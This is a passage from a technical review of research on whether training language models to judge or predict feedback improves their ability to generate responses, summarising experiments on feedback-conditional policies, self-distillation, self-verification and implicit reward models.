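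That model was much better at producing faults on request than at producing correct answers. The original model solved 63.8% of the problems. Asking for a response that would earn praise raised this by less than five percentage points, while asking for one that would earn harsh criticism lowered it by almost 47. Three of the four comments describe a correct answer, but between 31% and 46% of the responses to them were wrong.

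A perfect inverse should do much better than 68.5%. Half of the responses in the training data were correct, so if GPT-5-nano praised 90% of the correct responses and 10% of the wrong ones, 90% of the praised responses would be correct. That figure is only a rough guide because the test problems were different.

Part of the difficulty is that the model has to write its response one token at a time. If s is the response so far, the exact target for the next token t is

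P(t | x, s, c) = π₀(t | x, s) × P(c | x, s, t) / P(c | x, s),

where P(c | x, s) is the probability that the finished response will draw comment c. The model must therefore predict, before it has finished a solution, how a rater will judge it. This is easy for superfluous code, since the model can simply decide to write some. Predicting whether an unfinished proof will turn out correct can be as hard as finishing it. A model that answers the reverse question perfectly would need a good deal of forward knowledge too.

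### Praise that does not occur in the data

The derivation covers only comments that occur in the data. If no response to a prompt could receive the comment "flawless", then P(c | x) is zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The training loss does not depend on what the model does when someone requests that comment.

Luo and colleagues expect a language model's general knowledge to help it handle new combinations of feedback, much as an image generator trained on pictures of bananas and of surfers can draw a surfing banana. A model trained on the comments "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" might write code that is both correct and fast. Producing a better response than any in the data is harder, because the model has no example of that level of quality. The experiments don't test this, since the researchers took all the positive comments from the pool they had collected for training.

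If the original model never solves a problem, none of its responses to that problem earn the comment "correct", so the comment is new there even if it is common elsewhere. The first-stage results are consistent with this. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.8% to 68.7%, but on the much harder AIME 2024 it stayed at 7.5%, and on AIME 2025 it fell from 6.7% to 3.3%. The AIME tests are small, so this is weak evidence. After the online stage, the model reached 25.0% on AIME 2024.

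With numerical scores, one can at least calculate what a request for a rare score ought to do. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, assume that scores scatter around the true quality f(x, y) of a response. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the probability of a response given a requested score r is

P(y | x, r) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(−γ (f(x, y) − r)²),

where a larger γ means more consistent scoring.

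Suppose that 90% of responses have a quality of 6, 10% have a quality of 8, and γ is 0.25. Asking for a 6 produces one of the better responses 4% of the time, compared with 23% for an 8 and 69% for a 10. Of these, asking for a 10 works best even though no response deserves it, because raters who give a 10 are usually overrating one of the better responses. By the same formula, asking for a 12 would raise the share to 94%. But if the scale stops at 10, the training data contain no 12s, so a model trained on them could respond to that request in any way.

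### Asking for ten out of ten

Xu's team asked two versions of Mistral 7B for a response "that merits a perfect score of 10 out of 10" and for another that merited a 3. Both models had already been trained on preference data, but neither had been trained on examples that gave a score first and a response second. The team then used the two responses as the chosen and rejected ones in further preference training.

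This method needs no judge. When the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a judge instead, it gave a score of 4 out of 5 to about 80% of responses, so it rarely separated good responses from bad ones.

The models could answer the reverse question at least roughly. A separate reward model gave higher average rewards to responses written for higher requested scores. This ability may have come from pretraining, from the earlier preference training, or from both. Xu and colleagues also give a proof that responses written for the top score are better, but it assumes that the model already follows the formula above, and experiments are needed to show whether a prompted model does.

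The researchers repeated the process three times. They raised the score requested for the rejected response from 3 to 5, and then to either 7 or 9 (the paper gives both), so that the pairs became harder to tell apart. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to general instructions, corrected for length:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Mistral-Instruct-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, an existing preference-training method | 21.5% | 30.4% |
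| Model judges its own responses, best round | 20.8% | 27.9% |
| Pairs from requested scores, first round | 23.4% | 32.5% |
| Pairs from requested scores, third round | 25.9% | 34.5% |

When the rejected score stayed at 3, Mistral-7B reached only 23.7% in the third round.

The team also tried asking the model for a 10 directly, without the extra training. The win rate was 22.5%, one point above SimPO, but the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 6.0 to 5.5. Some answers began with remarks such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer", which the judge marked down. The researchers had removed such remarks from the training pairs. Training pairs are also easier to get right, because the response written for a 10 only has to be better than the one written for a 3, even if neither deserves the score requested.

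### Feedback as information about an attempt

A feedback-conditional policy treats feedback as a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) argue for treating it instead as information about whether an attempt achieved the user's goal and where it went wrong.

In the paper's example, a user asks for Python code that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." A feedback-conditional policy would learn to write this code when asked for a response that would receive that feedback. This teaches the policy what the feedback means, but not which part of the code caused the problem.

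Hübotter's method, SDPO, adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its original attempt. Training then moves the model without the feedback towards these new probabilities. With s for the response so far and f for the feedback, the training signal for token t is

log [π(t | x, f, s) / π(t | x, s)].

If the feedback lowers the probability of the faulty "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.3, the signal is log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, so the model becomes less likely to write it. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have a signal near zero.

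Both methods calculate the probability of a response given feedback, but only Luo's model answers the reverse question, because it produces the response that would receive that feedback. Hübotter's model produces the response that someone should give after reading the feedback.

On 131 recent programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a successful attempt at the same problem if the model had produced one. Accuracy was 39.9% after training with the program output alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both. Much of the benefit therefore came from the working solutions. SDPO also depends on the model's ability to use the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

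The main experiments compare SDPO with GRPO, not with a feedback-conditional policy, so they don't show which use of feedback works better. SDPO has an advantage when no attempt has yet received positive feedback, because it can learn from error messages from the start, while a feedback-conditional policy would have no positive examples until an attempt succeeded. When Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model.

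Feedback can also be wrong, and Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow mistaken ones. In SDPO, a mistaken comment could lower the probability of a correct step. In a feedback-conditional policy, mistaken praise trains the model towards giving a wrong response when someone asks for a good one.

### Learning both directions together

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that self-distillation from feedback brought only modest gains for agents that use tools. The feedback is whatever comes back after an action, such as a customer's order details or a program's output. It describes the result of the action but doesn't judge its quality.

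Their method, SELF, combines self-distillation with a forward task, in which the same model predicts the feedback from the action and everything before it. The total loss is

0.2 × prediction loss + 1.0 × distillation loss.

The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on customer-service tasks in an online shop and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to complete tasks across several apps. The figures for the shop tasks are the share solved at least once in four attempts.

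| Training | Shop, 4B | AppWorld, 4B | Shop, 8B | AppWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 16.7% | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| SDPO | 30.4% | 20.2% | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 28.6% | 39.1% | 32.1% |
| SELF | 38.7% | 32.1% | 43.2% | 35.7% |

GRPO received a reward for completing tasks, whereas SELF and SDPO used only the feedback. More informative feedback was not always more useful. When SDPO's feedback also included the correct outcomes and whether each attempt had succeeded, SDPO performed worse, and the smaller model's success rate in the shop fell from 30.4% to 22.5%.

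Removing each half of the loss shows how much the two depend on each other. These are the results for the smaller model in the shop. The third column gives the success rate of the teacher, the version of the model that sees the feedback during distillation.

| Training | Success | Success of the teacher | Feedback predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | – | 32% |
| Distillation only | 29.4% | 30.1% | – |
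| Prediction only | 20.1% | – | 37% |
| Both | 38.7% | 46.7% | 73% |

Learning to predict feedback made the teacher much better at using it, which gave the model better guidance. This is evidence that forward training can help a model choose actions when the feedback is in its prompt. Guo and colleagues measured whether the teacher completed the task, not whether it could identify the action that led to a given piece of feedback, so they didn't test the reverse question. Tool outputs may also be easier to predict than a reviewer's comments. The closest earlier method they name, RLTF, predicts written critiques instead.

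Raising the weight on prediction from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered success to 34.2%. A weight of 0.1 produced the best teacher, at 49.1%, but the model that learned from it reached only 36.5%.

Training the model only to predict feedback made it worse at its tasks than no training and barely improved its predictions. On AppWorld, task completion fell to 5.5% and prediction accuracy fell from 11% to 9%. This is possibly because the model learns from its own interactions, so as it gets worse at the tasks, the examples it collects become less useful. Luo's team saw a similar loss when they trained their model only to predict GPT-5-nano's comments on solutions, with its average mathematics score falling from 27.0% to 9.1%.

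## Whether learning to judge teaches a model to generate

Luo's and Guo's teams both found that training a model only to predict feedback made it worse at its tasks. Two other teams trained models only to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and those models solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them.

These experiments are the closest to a direct test of full inversion. A model learns to judge whether a solution is correct, and then has to produce a solution that would earn the verdict "correct". A strict test would also require solutions that would earn the verdict "incorrect", which neither team tried. The models could already solve many problems before this training, so what matters is how much the training improved them.

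### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds. In a computational gap, finding a solution takes more work than checking it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 can take many attempts, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. In a factual gap, recognising an answer is easier than remembering it, as when an exam question asks students to pick a name from a list. In an aesthetic gap, people can appreciate work they couldn't produce, such as Shakespeare's.

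Verification is also easier for language models because a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, any of which can be wrong. If a model gets each step of a 50-step solution right 98% of the time, about 36% of its solutions will be free of errors.

Comparing the two abilities takes some care, because guessing works much better on yes-or-no questions. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict.

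In one study, researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, using ten wordings of each. The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and for part of the training some judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers rewrote the statements to give each fact a new answer, the models switched to producing the new answers but accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. A model's judgments can therefore be a poor predictor of what it will generate.

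Models can also be better at generating than at judging. FLIP, which scores a response by recovering its prompt, relies on this in small models.

A good judge can always improve a model's output by picking the best of many attempts. It is harder to tell whether learning to judge makes a model's single attempts better.

### Training on verdicts alone

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. They trained one version with GRPO to solve mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer.

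The other version also wrote solutions during training but received no reward for them. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer. The model then read a problem with one of its own answers, said whether the answer was correct, and received a reward if its verdict was right. Half of the answers were correct, so giving the same verdict every time would be right only half the time. The researchers left out problems the model never answered correctly. Both versions trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size.

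These are the averages on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, the judges solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve them, with much shorter answers. The results varied by benchmark. On AIME 2025, for example, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 11.7% and the model trained to solve problems scored 18.1%.

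Chen and colleagues also asked the models to judge solutions written by another model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

They conclude that learning to judge improves generation but learning to generate does not improve judging. The second claim fits the results for the two smaller models but not the largest. Learning to solve problems improved the largest model's judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to judge.

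### How much the judges gained

Matching a model trained to solve problems is impressive only if that training worked well. The main comparison leaves out the untrained models, but another test includes the smallest one, and in that test learning to solve problems barely helped. With a majority vote over several of the model's answers, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 23.1% before training, 23.4% after learning to solve problems and 25.1% after learning to judge.

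It is unclear whether either kind of training helped the 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 70.9% on MATH-500 after learning to solve problems and 74.7% after learning to judge. Luo's team had got between 76% and 78% on the same benchmark from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model without either kind of training. The prompts and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough, but it makes a large gain on MATH-500 unlikely.

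The judges did become better at recovering from mistakes. Chen and colleagues took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert errors, and asked the models to continue. The judge reached the right answer more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to solve problems. The researchers think this also explains the shorter answers, because a model that can detect errors doesn't have to keep checking correct steps.

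Alternating between the two kinds of training helped somewhat more. It raised average accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three models, which is 0.9 to 2.5 points above training only to solve problems.

### Judging first and generating second

*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar approach on a much stronger 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers first fine-tuned it on worked solutions. This model and a smaller one then each wrote eight solutions to every training problem, and the researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The judge read a problem and a solution, wrote an analysis, and ended with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. As in Chen's experiment, the reward depended only on the verdict.

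In the full method, the model trained as a judge for 145 steps and then trained to solve problems for 105. The comparison model spent all 250 steps solving problems. The researchers also tested a model with only the judging stage. The other tasks in the table cover science, instruction following, programming, general knowledge and logic.

| Training | Mathematics | Tokens per answer | Other tasks | Tokens per answer |
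|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% | 9,100 |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% | 9,800 |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% | 8,500 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% | 9,100 |
| Both mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% | 12,400 |

Duo and colleagues compare the judging-only model with the full method and conclude that better judging does not reliably lead to better generation. But the judging-only model outscored the starting model on nine of the ten benchmarks. In mathematics it gained 1.9 points, almost as much as the model trained only on solving problems. On the other tasks it gained 3.3 points, while the solving-only model lost 0.8. Several of the mathematics tests are small, so differences of one or two points are uncertain.

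The judging-only model's mathematics answers stayed about the same length. They became much shorter only after the model was then trained to solve problems, and words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer during that stage. This suggests another reading of Chen's results on length, which compare judges with models trained to solve problems. The difference may have arisen because training lengthened the solvers' answers, rather than because learning to judge shortened the judges' answers.

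Both experiments lack a control with shuffled verdicts. Duo and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can raise scores even when the rewards are spurious. Training a judge on shuffled verdicts would show how much of the gain came from learning to judge and how much from the training procedure.

### How judging can be practice at solving

A judge that reasons in words can check an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. Suppose that it solves a fraction s of the problems correctly, and that half of the proposed answers are right. Whenever its own solution is right, so is its verdict. Whenever its own solution is wrong, it rejects the proposed answer, assuming that the two don't contain the same mistake. That verdict is right half the time, so

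accuracy of verdicts = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

A judge that solves 60% of the problems gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If it learns to solve 70%, it gives the right verdict 85% of the time. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore also rewards better solving, though the signal is weaker because a wrong solution often leads to a correct verdict.

If the judges learned this way, the reversal is less surprising, because the model's reasoning already includes generation even though the training targets are only judgements. The results don't show how much of the gain came from generating during reasoning and how much came from noticing errors, which could also help a model with its own work.

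The explanation would also fit the opposite result from Luo's team, whose model learned to reproduce GPT-5-nano's comments. Training a model to copy comments doesn't reward it for solving problems in its own way. It may also teach the model to respond to every problem with a comment, which would lower its score even if it could still find the answer.

### Implicit reward models

Some reward models judge responses by the probabilities they would use to generate them, so one might expect the two abilities to improve together. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that they need not. An implicit reward model is a language model whose reward for response y to prompt x is

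r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the model after training, π₀ is the original model and β is a positive constant. Direct preference optimisation, which Puri and Prakash used in their experiment with reversed labels, trains a language model by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to this reward.

The reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, so a response can have a high reward and still be very unlikely. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct solution from one in a million to eight in a million, and lowers that of a wrong one from 20% to 10%. Their rewards are 2.08β and −0.69β. The model ranks the correct solution higher but still writes the wrong one 12,500 times as often.

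The team's theorem extends this to every correct and incorrect response. Let p be the total probability that the original model gives to correct responses, and let δ be the margin by which their rewards must exceed all the others. We can multiply the probability of each correct response by k = e^(δ/β), leave the rest unchanged, and divide everything by

Z = 1 + p(k − 1)

so that the probabilities add up to one. Each correct response now has a reward of δ − β ln Z and each incorrect one has −β ln Z, which gives the required margin. The total probability of a correct response is pk/Z, which is at most pk. With p at one in a billion and k at 100, the model judges every response perfectly but produces a correct one about once in ten million attempts.

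The theorem proves that a perfect judge can be a very poor generator, but it doesn't prove that training will produce one. The bound is also loose when β is small. With β = 0.01, which the researchers used in their experiments, a margin of 1 gives k = e^100, so the bound would allow the model to generate correct responses almost every time.

### The Hamiltonian cycle test

The researchers therefore tested the idea on a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route through ten points only requires confirming that it visits each point once and that its ten links exist. A solver may have to search through many routes to find a valid one, since ten points can form 181,440 cycles.

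The team trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on 1,000 networks. For each network, the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that did not form one. They also trained an ordinary scalar reward model, which they call explicit, on the same data.

| Measure | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comparisons on training networks | 100% | 100% |
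| Correct comparisons on 200 new networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit model could tell correct routes from incorrect ones almost perfectly, but it wrote no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data. That data included a correct route for each of those networks, and training directly changed the probabilities the model assigned to the routes in the data.

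This is a clear case of forward training failing to teach a model to produce the response. But the zero result is imprecise, because the researchers drew only one route per network. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would have produced about one correct route. The model may therefore have done slightly better than random guessing, which the theorem would allow.

### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

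Implicit reward models tend to be less accurate than explicit ones on new data. Some researchers had attributed this to implicit models having to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. The Hamiltonian cycle test is evidence against this explanation, because the implicit model judged slightly better than the explicit one without learning to generate.

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit models rely too heavily on particular words. If the internal vectors from which an explicit model computes its rewards stay fixed during training, one training step changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

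h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected),

where each h is the vector for a response and the dot measures how well two vectors align. A new response with a similar meaning to the chosen one usually has a similar vector, so its reward rises too, even if the wording is different.

In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Suppose all responses are single words, and the model learns to prefer "yes" to "no". Training adjusts the entries for those two words but not those for "certainly" and "nope", so the difference in reward between the two new words never changes. The researchers prove that the model's accuracy on such new words stays at 50%.

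Implicit models can do worse than chance on longer responses. The team trained models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Explicit models preferred agreement every time. Implicit models had also been perfect on the original wording, but preferred agreement in only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs.

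Ordinary preference data produced a smaller gap. These are the average accuracies of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons of chatbot responses:

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

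Implicit models did better on new subjects. Reliance on wording does not explain this, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. The results on paraphrases matter for generation because a response written from scratch will rarely repeat the wording of the training examples. A model that has mainly learned which words to favour when judging has little general knowledge to apply when it writes.

### Listing every acceptable answer

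Many responses can earn the same judgement, so another way to reverse a judge's question is to ask for all of them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one test the model judged whether each word followed the rule, and in the other it listed all the words that did. Since the model could see all the candidates, it didn't have to come up with any words.

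The researchers scored both tests with F1, the measure that FLIP uses to compare instructions. Here it penalises missing words as well as wrong ones.

| Model | Judging each word | Listing all the words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.599 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.769 | 0.483 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.932 | 0.673 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.961 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5.1 with written reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with written reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 |

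Without written reasoning, every model was better at judging words than at listing them. Some of the difference came from the format. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.396 when it wrote a list and 0.528 when it filled in a yes-or-no entry for each word. It scored 0.761 when it judged words one at a time.

The models understood the rules. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.978 and 0.999 when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it to the words. They had trouble applying the rule to the whole list in a single pass. Written reasoning helps because it lets a model check the words one by one.

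A related experiment on programming had less encouraging results. Models read a description of a task and wrote a set of tests that should accept every correct program. Four Qwen2.5 models judged individual programs with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, but their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The tests rejected at least 93% of the incorrect ones, so they were too strict. Many specified the wrong output or imposed requirements that weren't in the description.

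Written reasoning helped less here, perhaps because the description did not give a simple rule. On 80 tasks, it raised the F1 score of Claude's tests from 0.650 to 0.864, compared with 0.960 for Claude's judgements. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.558 to 0.477, though the drop could be due to chance.

Models were also much worse at noticing when a right word had been removed from a correct list than when a wrong one had been added. If developers use a list written by a model to supply rewards, training penalises any correct answers the list leaves out. In one experiment with word rules, using a model's list instead of the complete one lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

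The results show that a model can answer the forward question for each candidate and still fail to collect the answers to the reverse one. They don't show whether training a model as a judge would transfer, because none of these models was trained that way for the experiment.

### When judging carries over to generation

Written reasoning is the most obvious difference between the successes and the failures. The mathematics judges could reason before giving a verdict. Razin's implicit models only compared the probabilities of finished responses, and they did not learn to produce any correct cycles. Reasoning also nearly closed the gap between judging and listing words. But the training experiments used different models, tasks and methods, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A fairer comparison would train two copies of the same Qwen model, one to reason before its verdict and one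 to output only a verdict.

The starting model's abilities probably also matter. *Learning to Self-Verify* excluded problems that the model never solved, and Duo and colleagues favoured problems with both right and wrong solutions. The judges therefore worked mostly on problems that the model could solve at least some of the time. Duo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mainly makes a model's existing successful reasoning more likely. Judging might do the same, in which case it would help a model that solves a problem 20% of the time but not one that never solves it. Pythia-1B probably had almost no ability to find Hamiltonian cycles, so training would have had little to strengthen.

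Checkable answers make transfer easier because a judge can compare its own result with the proposed one. This doesn't work when the question is which of two short stories readers would prefer, because writing a third story wouldn't show which of the two is better. The judge would have to learn what readers like, and then use that knowledge when writing. A feedback-conditional policy practises the second step directly, but a judge does not.

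A checkable answer is not enough by itself, since the Hamiltonian cycles were checkable too. The benefit also seems to extend beyond the subject of the training. Duo's judge trained only on mathematics, but its score for following instructions rose from 80.6% to 85.9%, and its programming score rose from 57.4% to 61.4%. Practice at solving mathematics problems can't easily explain this, because the model trained only to solve them improved by less than a point in programming and got slightly worse at following instructions. Learning to look for errors may have made the judge more careful in general.

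There is much less evidence from preference data. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) describes a model for images and text that was trained to pick the better of two responses, using about 40,000 pairs. The researchers removed the explanations from the original data, so the model had to find its own reasons, and rewarded it for matching the preference labels. It reportedly got better at producing responses on a wide range of tasks. This is closer to ordinary reward modelling than the mathematics experiments are, but the labels came partly from AI models, whose preferences may be easier to learn than people's.
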